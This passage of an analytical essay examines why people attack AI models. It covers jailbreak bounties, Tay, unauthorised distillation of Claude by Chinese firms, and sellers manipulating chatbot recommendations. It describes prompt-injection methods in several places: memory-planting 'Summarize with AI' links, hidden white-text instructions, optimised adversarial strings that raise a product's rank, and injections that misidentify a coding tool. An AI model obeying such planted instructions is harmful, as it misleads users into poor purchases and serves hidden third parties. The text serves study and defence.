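The money on offer is still growing. Gray Swan repeated its prompt-injection contest through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) by the developer Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents as companies deploy them. It calls the bounty the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far, but as a sponsor it has an interest in promoting it. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming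 contest* that Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prize money. The following month OpenAI raised the top payment in its bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for reported flaws, to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

Most jailbreaks would earn nothing from these bounties. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) explains that OpenAI's separate public programme for safety problems excludes jailbreaks, as well as any bypass of content rules that has no effect on safety or abuse. The only reward for a harmless jailbreak would be the fun of it. OpenAI runs restricted programmes for jailbreaks in particularly dangerous areas. The one for biology pays up to $50,000 for a technique that reliably defeats the model's protections,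 according to NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push*. Entrants must apply, meet OpenAI's criteria and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Under that agreement, the programme suits people who want money or are worried about biological weapons, and curious people can still find out whether the protections hold. People who mainly want recognition get much less from it because they can't show anyone what they did. A public leaderboard offers them recognition but does less for people motivated by money or worry about biological weapons. An owner who wants to draw all these people away from unsupervised attacks probably needs both.

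### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that was designed to talk like a young American, on Twitter. Within hours, users got it to post racist, antisemitic and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft took it down after about 16 hours. Some of the worst posts came from a feature that made the bot repeat whatever a user told it to, and others seem to have come from what it picked up in conversation. Microsoft apologised two days after the launch and blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users. Tay reappeared briefly the following week and was then taken offline permanently.

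The usual explanation is that people attacked the bot for laughs. Because the attackers were mostly anonymous, that is an inference from the posts and from the message boards where users egged each other on. Some of them may have believed the slogans they fed to the bot, and for them the attack was also propaganda.

If amusement was the main motive, the attack on Tay fits poorly with the idea of play as harmless tinkering. One offensive post would have satisfied anyone who was curious about whether Tay could be corrupted. The joke depended on the posts being public, and it was funnier because Tay carried the name of a very large company. On this reading, embarrassing Microsoft was a means to amusement rather than revenge, since the same users would presumably have enjoyed the same trick on a bot from any other well-known company.

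No single user had to want Tay taken offline. Each could have wanted just one outrageous post to show his friends, and the posts together would still have made the product impossible to keep online. One of Inie's participants thought nobody should care if a chatbot says something rude that only the person who provoked it sees. But he saw real harm in social-media bots that people could trick into insulting others, because the user was then trolling those people through the bot.

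### A harmless jailbreak in other hands

The same participant described a website that generated illustrated children's stories. When someone showed it to him, he noticed that it was open to prompt injection. He didn't attack it himself, but he explained the attack to that person, who tried it. The site began to display pictures of people being beheaded.

His part in this was an explanation, which he may have given out of interest or as a warning. Nobody can tell from a jailbreak alone why someone devised it. Suppose a customer finds a prompt that makes the shop's assistant talk like a pirate, and posts it because it's funny. She doesn't want anyone's data, and her own use of the jailbreak harms nobody. But if the same prompt also stops the assistant from refusing to discuss other customers' orders, a thief can copy it from her post without needing her curiosity or skill.

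Sharing jailbreaks was central to the community that Inie and colleagues studied. A few prolific users kept collections that became public resources, which model developers also used to find out what to fix. One participant recalled only one negative response, a complaint that he was making jailbreaks popular by publicising them. This may mean that the sharing did little harm, or that people harmed by a jailbreak seldom know who posted it.

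### Does curiosity make an attack benign?

People who defend curious attackers often rely on an argument of roughly this form:

1. A curious attacker wants to learn something and does not want to harm anyone.
2. Someone who does not want to harm anyone will cause little or no harm.
3. Therefore an attack made out of curiosity is benign.

The first premise is nearly true by definition if curiosity is the only motive. Often it isn't, and the participant who was both entranced and looking for a job is probably more typical than someone who was only curious. But neither of his motives required him to hurt anybody, so mixed motives alone don't refute the argument.

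The Morris worm shows that the second premise is false. Harm can also come through other people, as it did on the children's website, or build up from many small acts, as it did with Tay. Sometimes the damage is part of the experiment. The student could only learn how many accounts would break the shop's live recommendations by breaking them, and his good intentions did not help the sellers who lost a week's trade. He was careless to use the live model when a test copy would have done, but that doesn't rule out curiosity as his motive.

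Whether an attack is benign depends on the attacker's conduct rather than on curiosity. The conditions are that the attacker works on a copy or in a private chat, tells the owner before anyone else, and holds back whatever others could misuse. Carlini and colleagues met most of these, and their attack can reasonably be called benign, small costs aside. A bored contractor who followed the same rules only for the fee would be just as harmless, and Carlini's group would have been no less curious if they had published the method in 2023 without warning anyone.

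Curiosity does support the weaker claim that curious attackers are easy to redirect. If the shop offers the student a test copy and promises to answer his questions, he has no reason to keep attacking the real one. The expelled seller would refuse the offer, because attacking a test copy wouldn't drive away the shop's customers. Contests and bounties depend on this difference in motive, and the number of people who take part suggests that it is real.

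Researchers disagree about when to publish attacks. Carlini and colleagues argue that a weakness exists whether or not anyone reports it, and that malicious people are likely to find the simple ones themselves. They had some evidence for this, since another group discovered the same weakness they did at about the same time. Creo and colleagues worry that researchers will devise attacks more sophisticated than ordinary users would ever come up with, and that laypeople will then copy them. These positions are compatible. A simple weakness that the owner can fix within 90 days is a good candidate for publication, because keeping it secret would protect few people for long. The case for publishing is much weaker for an elaborate attack that no one else was likely to find and that the owner can't stop, because it can hurt people even if the researcher was only curious.

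## Copying a competitor's model

Carlini's group deleted what they had recovered from OpenAI's models. A company that copies a competitor's model wants to keep the copy and build a product with it, so that it has the competitor's capabilities without paying to develop them.

Copying and sabotage can both help a company compete, but they are hard to combine. A saboteur gains when the competitor's model gives bad answers, while a copier trains a new model on those answers, and the new model tends to repeat their mistakes. A rival copying the shop's chat assistant would therefore benefit if the shop improved it. The rival might want the assistant to fail once the copy was finished, but that would take a second attack.

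### How answers become training data

Distilling a competitor's language model works much like copying the shop's recommendation model, except that the copier learns from text instead of ranked lists. The company writes prompts that exercise the skill it is after, such as fixing faulty code, and stores the answers of the competitor's model, called the teacher. It then throws out the bad ones, for example by running the code to see if it works, and trains its own model, the student, on the rest:

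$$\min_{\theta} \; -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log p_{\theta}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the teacher's answer, *y*ₜ is the answer's *t*-th token, and *p* is the probability that the student, with weights *θ*, assigns to that token given the prompt and the preceding tokens. Training adjusts the weights so that the student assigns high probability to the teacher's answers.

A company distilling its own model has access to more information than a competitor copying it. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) describes a form of distillation in which the student learns to match the teacher at every layer. A competitor using the model as a customer can't do this because it sees only the final text. Copiers therefore value reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, because they show the student how to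 reach an answer.

*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times and based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes one case. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query.

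Distillation can be cheap because the owner has already paid for the expert-written examples, failed experiments and computing time behind each answer. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), citing Fortune, puts the price of Claude Fable, the most advanced model from the US developer Anthropic, at $50 per million output tokens. If an answer averaged 2,000 tokens, 5,000 answers would cost $500 at that price and 13 million would cost $1.3 million. Long reasoning traces would cost more. A copier can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts instead of paying human graders.

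The savings are limited because the student still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train on. Distillation also can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, according to The Straits Times. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

### Two uses for a copy

Oliynyk and colleagues, who surveyed more than 100 papers on model stealing and defences against it, describe two goals for attackers, which they call "incentives". One is to exploit the copy, or part of it, for example to avoid daily limits and fees or to reuse a novel architecture for a different task. The other is to prepare further attacks that require full access to a model.

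These two uses call for different copies. A rival shop that wants its own detector for counterfeit watches would prefer a copy without the original's mistakes, while a counterfeiter wants a copy that makes the same mistakes, so that retouched photos that fool the copy also fool the shop. The survey distinguishes accuracy, which compares the copy's predictions with the truth, from fidelity, which compares them with the target's predictions, right or wrong. For a counterfeiter, the most relevant measure is transferability, the share of deceptive inputs made for the copy that also deceive the target.

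Neither of the two incentives is specific to competitors. The first applies to both a student avoiding a fee and a company planning a rival product, although the company threatens the owner's business far more. The second could apply to sabotage if a competitor used the copy to practice attacks. The best-known accusations of copying involve the first incentive.

### Anthropic's allegations of February 2026

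In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extracting capabilities from its Claude models through over 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These are one company's claims about its competitors, and they rest largely on logs that outsiders can't inspect.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Alleged targets | Anthropic's stated basis for attribution |
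|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against a rubric, and censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive queries | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision; later, reasoning traces | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
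| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use and orchestration | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product roadmap |

Anthropic also says it compared internet addresses and that, in some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the three companies allegedly bought access through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with other customers' requests.

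MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the alleged exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are about 30 times the number of answers the Shanghai researchers selected, so even that small share could have made a useful training set.

Anthropic says that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If so, this is the best evidence of copying rather than sabotage, because a saboteur would not have benefited from Claude's improvement as MiniMax did. Otherwise, the evidence about who sent the queries is stronger than the evidence about why, since a company might want thousands of coding answers just to write software.

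Anthropic had a political interest in the accusation as well as a commercial one. It supports US restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, and it argued that people who don't know about distillation wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the restrictions fail. These interests are a reason to want independent evidence, though they don't make the account false.

### Later accusations and the replies

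OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, after DeepSeek's cheap R1 model became a surprise success, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* says that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had not presented a detailed explanation. The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data* notes that Google has reported similar attempts. Because three companies have reported the same thing, it is less likely that one invented it, but all three would gain from restrictions on their Chinese competitors.

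By September, Anthropic's accusations had grown to cover seven Chinese companies, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports much larger figures than February's. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, through more than 3,500 accounts. Each request allegedly carried the same instruction, which made Claude set out its reasoning before it answered. Anthropic attributed 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over the same three months and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

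Moonshot may also have used some of this traffic to serve its own customers. According to Infobae, Anthropic claims that Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 customer queries to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's answers as its own Kimi model's. Moonshot could then have sold the answers immediately, whether or not it also kept them for training. The customers could have been harmed too, because some of the exchanges Anthropic saw contained sensitive information, according to Exame.

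The accused companies have said little publicly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, includes no reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, report that Alibaba had not responded in June when they asked about an earlier version of the accusation. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind the American leaders. SenseTime was one of the seven companies that Anthropic named in September.

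Other researchers have questioned the evidence rather than defended the practice. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat several leading American models on programming tests, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable to develop it. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that users circulated a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude, and that Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. But Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers objected that evidence of distillation was lacking, and that some of them pointed to K3's technical innovations. A model that calls itself Claude has probably trained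 on Claude's output, but it could have picked up some of that output from the public web, so the name alone doesn't show that Moonshot collected it from Anthropic.

### What governments and companies did next

US officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, The Straits Times reports. The Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. On 23 July the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. Four days later, China told the United States to stop politicising technology and trade, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

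In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory about the copying of American models, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They named six companies, said that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. They also advised American developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so the developer being copied would be the one degrading a competitor's model.

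The advisory is official, but it may rest partly on the same evidence, since Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities. In it, NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but the dates still don't fit. The discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the advisory for details, though it doesn't show that DeepSeek distilled nothing.

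*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the United States had not sanctioned any company over distillation by adding it to the Entity List. No court appears to have ruled on these campaigns, and Anthropic had announced no lawsuit when Lichtenberg wrote about the first accusations. The companies have relied more on their own measures. The Insider reports that in April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share data about copying attempts. Zhou reports that Anthropic later stopped letting users edit a conversation's history, which had been one way to extract reasoning.

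These defences may be working. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.AI missed its November date for a new flagship model, which an anonymous source blamed partly on better safeguards against distillation. If the source is right, the delay suggests that Z.AI had depended to some extent on answers from American models. But in the same month Z.AI released another model, built on an existing one, and credited its performance to a new design. The delay doesn't settle how much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress, which is still disputed. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

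### Is "attack" the right word?

Anthropic calls these campaigns attacks, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists distillation as one of seven areas of harm, which also include surveillance and biological misuse. Unauthorised distillation is an attack in the broad sense of a deliberate act that makes a model reveal something against its owner's wishes. In its ordinary sense, "attack" implies more hostility, and whether that sense fits depends on what the copier did.

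The false accounts show that the companies were evading Anthropic's ban on selling Claude to anyone in China. Only the pattern of their queries suggests that they were copying the model, because a Chinese company that just wanted help with its emails would also have needed a reseller. The accounts are still the best argument for calling the copying an attack, and Anthropic and the US agencies both stress them. A customer who uses thousands of false identities presumably knows that the owner would object.

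Anthropic also relies on its terms of service. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic bars customers from training competing systems without permission and that OpenAI has a similar restriction with some exceptions. Breaking such a term wrongs the model's owner, but people don't usually call a breach of contract an attack.

Copying can also deprive the original developer of the return on its investment. Anthropic complains that competitors can acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them. If that became easy enough, fewer companies would pay for the original research. This is a serious reason to discourage copying, but the developer's loss alone doesn't make copying an attack, because a competitor with better engineers could take just as many customers.

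Chinese officials and Tian answer that distillation is normal practice. Their opponents partly agree. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method", and Kratsios has said that lawful distillation is important to open innovation. But Anthropic's example is a developer distilling its own model into a smaller one, and the technique's wide use doesn't show that anyone may use it on a competitor's model without permission.

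The copiers also paid, which weakens the comparison with theft, and the owner still has its model afterwards. The NSA, CISA and FBI themselves describe Chinese companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. An owner can reply that it sold the answers on condition that nobody used them to train a competitor, and that it priced each subscription for one person rather than a team. Both replies are fair, but they are complaints about a customer breaking the terms of a sale, not about theft.

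The accusers were mocked most for having trained their own models on other people's work. Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries, and that it faced a separate case over collecting text from Reddit. Online commentators found it hard to sympathise with its complaint. Anthropic's conduct doesn't excuse anyone else's, but a company that defends learning from text without the writers' consent can't easily claim that learning from its model's text is wrong in itself. It can still object to how a competitor obtained the text, as the authors did about the pirated books.

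Copying a model is most clearly an "attack" when the copier defeats a protection. According to Infobae, Anthropic claims that Moonshot replayed material between sessions to get at reasoning that Claude's safeguards were supposed to hide. NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used prompt injections to try to convince Anthropic's coding tool that it was a MiniMax product. The word is least suited to the Shanghai researchers, who openly described in a paper how they had used OpenAI's answers. Much of the alleged traffic is between these cases, consisting of ordinary-looking questions sent in enormous numbers under false names. "Unauthorised copying" is a more accurate term for that than "attack" or "theft".

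## Influencing a model's answers for commercial gain

A kettle seller may attack someone else's model so that its answers favour his kettle or put shoppers off another one. He may not want a model himself, unlike a company that copies a competitor's model to get good answers from its own.

A kettle seller who manipulates a model's recommendations to make money needs shoppers to keep trusting the model, because they won't act on recommendations they don't believe. The harm falls mostly on shoppers, who may buy a worse kettle, and on honest sellers, who lose the sale.

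### Where search optimisation ends

Search engine optimisation (SEO) means designing web pages to rank higher in search results. Marketers now do something similar for chatbots that search the web, often calling it generative engine optimisation. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) notes that search engines recommend some techniques, such as descriptive page addresses, and prohibit others, such as stuffing a page with keywords.

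One way to tell whether a seller is manipulating a chatbot is to ask whether they would still publish the content if only people read web pages. They would still list a kettle's noise level in decibels, but they would have no reason to include an instruction to chatbots in tiny white letters on a white background, because people can't see it and it wouldn't help the seller if they could.

The test can flag legitimate content and miss manipulation. Sellers publish product data in formats that only software reads, and search engines approve of this and use the data. A fake review fools people as well as models, so a dishonest seller would publish it either way. It therefore also helps to ask whether the model's owner would object if they knew the content's purpose. Google presumably would. Search Engine Journal's *The Grounding Wars Are Coming* reports that Google has clarified that its search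 spam policies also cover attempts to manipulate AI responses.

Some content is hard to classify even with both questions. *E-GEO* (2025) tests software that rewrites product listings to rank higher with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Shoppers also read these listings, so a clearer description could help them as much as the seller. Nestaas and colleagues give a harder example, a website that claims to "sell the best and cheapest smartphones" because shoppers are likely to search for those words. Language models tend to favour text that closely matches the query, so the claim may get the site recommended even if it's false. But advertisers made such boasts long before chatbots existed. Whether a model's owner should object depends largely on whether the boast is true, and nobody can check that for every page on the web.

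### Recommendation poisoning

The best evidence that ordinary businesses attack models for commercial gain comes from Microsoft (2026). Its security researchers examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies to plant favourable instructions in assistants' memory, and named the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning". All the companies were legitimate businesses, in industries including finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products.

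The method works because many assistants accept links that open them with a message already filled in, and many store facts about a user for later conversations. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website, and the button's link opens the assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If this works, the assistant saves the instruction as though it were the user's own preference, and may favour the company weeks later when the user asks a related question. This is a form of prompt injection. It isn't data poisoning in the usual sense, because it doesn't change the training data.

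Most of the examples Microsoft published are instructions for the assistant to treat the company behind them as an authority or to cite it in future. The most aggressive insert whole passages of marketing copy. None is an instruction to criticise a competitor. Microsoft does use the label "competitor sabotage" for an imagined case in which an assistant keeps suggesting one invoicing tool to a freelancer, but that is promotion, which harms rival tools only by taking their customers.

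Some of the companies may not have thought of this as an attack. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools that anyone can add to a website. Their makers advertise them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". A marketing employee might see little difference between installing one and adding a button for sharing an article. The hidden instruction still fails the test, because no company would print it for human readers.

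Microsoft did not measure how many assistants stored the instructions, or whether they changed any answer or purchase. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier on poisoned advice is hypothetical. The findings are therefore much stronger evidence that companies want to influence assistants than that they succeed. The count is also a poor measure of how common the practice is, because the researchers could find only links that somebody had emailed.

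### A paid service

In China, companies can hire agencies to influence chatbots' answers. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) describes agencies that publish promotional articles, made-up product reviews and advice from invented experts wherever chatbots are likely to find them. An exposé in March revealed the practice and showed that chatbots had recommended a smart bracelet that didn't exist. The agencies carried on, and the publicity made more people aware of the business. Some agencies that used to offer to make models recommend a brand now offer to improve the "accuracy" of models' information about it.

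Wang Dingtao, who follows the business for an industry association, told the newspaper that agencies show their results by asking the chatbot a question before and after the campaign. The work counts as basically complete once the client's brand appears in the answer. An agency that uses this test would have little reason to publish its articles if chatbots didn't draw on them.

Wang says that many clients are small or new brands that can't afford to advertise on large platforms, or makers of high-margin health products and cosmetics. This fits a commercial motive, since many of these clients would presumably give up the fake reviews if they could afford advertising that reached the same customers.

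### Early demonstrations

Nestaas and colleagues showed in 2024 that such attacks could work on search assistants in public use. They put 50 pages advertising fictitious cameras, books and news on their own web domain, and hid instructions to the model in some of them. They then asked Perplexity and Microsoft's Bing Copilot for recommendations.

In one test, Bing always recommended both of two comparable fake cameras when neither camera's page carried an attack. When one page did, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Bing had already been recommending the favoured camera every time, so the whole difference came from it recommending the other camera less often. In another test, the fake cameras competed with cameras from established brands. Bing recommended the fake product 34.0% of the time without an attack and 59.4% with one, compared with 57.9% for the real cameras.

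The researchers also rewrote the descriptions of news plugins, add-on tools that a model chooses between. Wildly exaggerated claims, including false accusations against rival providers, raised a plugin's selection rate from 0% to over 90% in some cases, but calling a plugin the best source of news on the internet wasn't enough to sway the model.

The attack text doesn't have to be on the page that benefits. Nestaas and colleagues got Bing to cite only one fictitious newspaper by putting instructions on a different site. This worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for direct attacks. In 80% of the successful cases, Bing's answer didn't mention the site with the instructions. A seller could use this to deny involvement, and someone else could use it to frame an innocent seller.

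The researchers acknowledge a weakness in their experiments. Their pages ranked too low for an ordinary search to find, so they told the assistants to search their domain, which a real shopper wouldn't do. As a check, they added a footnote to their laboratory's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. Bing repeated the claim in all five trials of a general question, but a page faces much less competition in a search about one laboratory than in a search about cameras.

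Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, used a method that requires the model's weights. They gave Llama-2, an open model, the details of ten fictitious coffee machines and asked it to recommend an affordable one. It almost never recommended one of the machines, which was priced at $199. An optimisation program then built a string of text for that machine's listing by repeatedly swapping tokens for ones that made the model more likely to name the machine first. After 100 rounds, the machine was the top recommendation.

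The result depended on the order in which the model received the listings. In 200 runs with the listings shuffled, the string improved the machine's rank about 40% of the time and changed nothing about 60% of the time. For an $89 machine that usually came second, a string built the same way lowered its rank about as often as it raised it. Shuffling the listings while building the string made it far more reliable.

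Kumar and Lakkaraju describe a vendor's use of this method as "not malicious in intent". That is fair if it means the vendor wishes nobody harm, but the shopper asked for an affordable coffee machine and got a recommendation for a $199 one.

### Newer models and the open web

Later tests have found similar effects in newer models. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) reports on simulated product searches with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5, Claude-4 and Grok-3, using products from 15 Amazon categories. The best strategy put the chosen product first in 80.3% of cases and in the top five in 91.4%. Without an attack, the models' recommendations largely followed the order of the search results they received, so ordinary SEO remains valuable to sellers.

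A false claim may be enough to change a model's recommendations, even without any instruction to the model. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* describes a test in which Fractl, a digital marketing agency, placed an invented company among five real ones in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended it in 94% to 100% of runs. Only Claude Fable 5, the newest model in the test, consistently said it couldn't verify the company and left it out. Fractl also found that asking the same question twice changed about half of the recommended brands on several platforms, so a single screenshot of a chatbot praising a product is poor evidence that anyone manipulated the chatbot.

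These simulations guarantee that the model sees the attacker's text, which is a large part of what a real seller has to achieve. Tests on live systems have had more mixed results. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who got ChatGPT to recommend an invented deodorant brand over real ones. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite, and four tools cited it within a week. Their posts on other topics mostly failed. The invented concept might have succeeded because it had no competing pages, an advantage a kettle seller would not have.

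Hidden instructions already exist on the web, but they are rare and often don't work. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* and confirmed 15,300 instructions on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. Most of the instructions came from a few recurring templates. Some were meant to manipulate reputations, and others to disrupt AI systems or protect the page's content from them. In 5,200 experiments with 13 models, compliance reached at most 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. Sellers who paste in a standard template will probably succeed much less often than researchers did in the simulations, where they had tuned the text to the task.

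People also use the same methods for other reasons. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a BBC journalist who got ChatGPT to call him a renowned hot-dog-eating champion, purely to prove that he could. The article is mainly about a test by the company Podqi, in which risky shopping sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Those figures don't show that fraudsters were targeting chatbots, because a fake shop set up to steal from people would be online even if no model ever read it.

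### The sellers' dilemma

If one seller can gain by manipulating an assistant, the others have a reason to do the same. To test what happens when several do, Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing and Perplexity to choose among four products and varied how many of the product pages carried attacks. A seller who wasn't attacking would have done better by starting, no matter how many others already were. But when all of them attacked, the assistants recommended every product less often than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, which they tested through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when several pages carried attacks.

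This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) gives formulas for two sellers. To illustrate them with invented numbers, suppose that 100 shoppers a month ask an assistant for a kettle and buy whichever one it recommends. An attack works half the time and costs as much as the profit on ten sales. If both sellers' attacks work at once, the answers become so poor that only 60 shoppers still buy.

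A seller who attacks alone gets all 100 sales if the attack works and 50 if it fails. The attacker averages 75 sales, or 65 after the cost, and the other seller averages 25. If both attack, each gets 30, 100, 0 or 50 sales with equal probability, which averages 45, or 35 after the cost.

| Average monthly sales, less the cost of attacking (A, B) | B holds off | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds off** | 50, 50 | 25, 65 |
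| **A attacks** | 65, 25 | 35, 35 |

Seller A does better by attacking whether B holds off (65 against 50) or attacks (35 against 25), and the same is true for B. So both attack and get 35 each, although they would get 50 each if neither attacked.

Sellers who meet month after month might manage to hold off. Suppose that each will refrain until the other attacks, and then attack forever. Hu shows that neither will start if

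$$\delta \ge \frac{T - R}{T - Q}$$

where *δ* is the value a seller places on next month's profit relative to this month's, *T* is the payoff from attacking alone, *R* the payoff when both hold off, and *Q* the payoff when both attack. In the example this gives (65 − 50)/(65 − 35), or 0.5, so sellers will hold off if next month's profit matters to them at least half as much as this month's.

Making attacks less likely to succeed can make sellers more likely to attack. Suppose instead that an attack costs only two sales, that two successful attacks leave just 20 buyers, and that *δ* is 0.6. By Hu's formula, the sellers hold off if attacks work 90% of the time, because a lasting fight would ruin them both. If the assistant's owner cuts the success rate to 40%, both attacks seldom succeed together, so the sellers have less to fear from a fight and attacking becomes profitable. Hu suggests that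 owners also raise the cost of an attack, for instance by penalising sellers whose attacks fail.

Hu assumes that each seller can see what the other did, which is unlikely when the instructions are hidden. He accepts that cooperation would be harder to sustain if they couldn't. Nestaas and colleagues measured recommendations rather than sales, and a shopper whose assistant won't recommend a kettle may well buy one anyway, so the joint loss could be smaller than in the table. The sellers lose only because they depend on the assistant, and someone who wanted to hurt its owner would want every seller to attack.

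### False ratings and rival sellers

Sellers were using false ratings to manipulate shared models before chatbots gave them another way to do it. Push attacks promote a product, and nuke attacks demote one. Both serve the same commercial motive, and which is more profitable depends partly on the number of rivals.

Suppose a shop ranks kettles by average rating. A seller's kettle has 20 ratings averaging 3.5 stars, and its only rival has 20 averaging 4.5. Ten fake five-star ratings would raise his kettle's average only to 4.0, but ten fake one-star ratings for the rival would lower its average to 3.3 and put his kettle first. With 30 such rivals, demoting them all this way would take 300 fake ratings, whereas 41 fake five-star ratings would put his kettle ahead of them all. Real recommendation models are more complicated than an average, but a seller in a crowded market still has good reason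 to promote his own product, and demotion makes more sense against one strong rival.

Chatbots may have made it easier to demote a competitor. Nestaas and colleagues knew of no clear way to push a competitor's page down in traditional search, apart from removing links to it, whereas a chatbot can read a false claim about a competitor and repeat it. Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?* quotes Jordan Parkes, who runs a research company, as saying that competitors can't really lower a brand's rank in ChatGPT but "can definitely trash your reputation". Charlie Marchant, the head of an SEO agency, told Digiday that competitors could fund hostile forum posts and reviews for AI search systems to find. Both have services to sell to worried brands, and Marchant described a possibility rather than an actual case. There is much less evidence that sellers use chatbots to disparage rivals than that they use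 them for promotion.

Demoting a competitor's kettle through the shop's model is different from attacking a competitor's own model, but the two are easy to confuse if the shop also sells a kettle under its own brand. A seller who posts fake one-star ratings for that kettle is attacking a model owned by a competitor. He still needs shoppers to trust the shop's recommendations, because he hopes his kettle will be next on the list. He would no longer need that trust if he left to open his own shop.

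## Damaging a model to hurt or deter its owner

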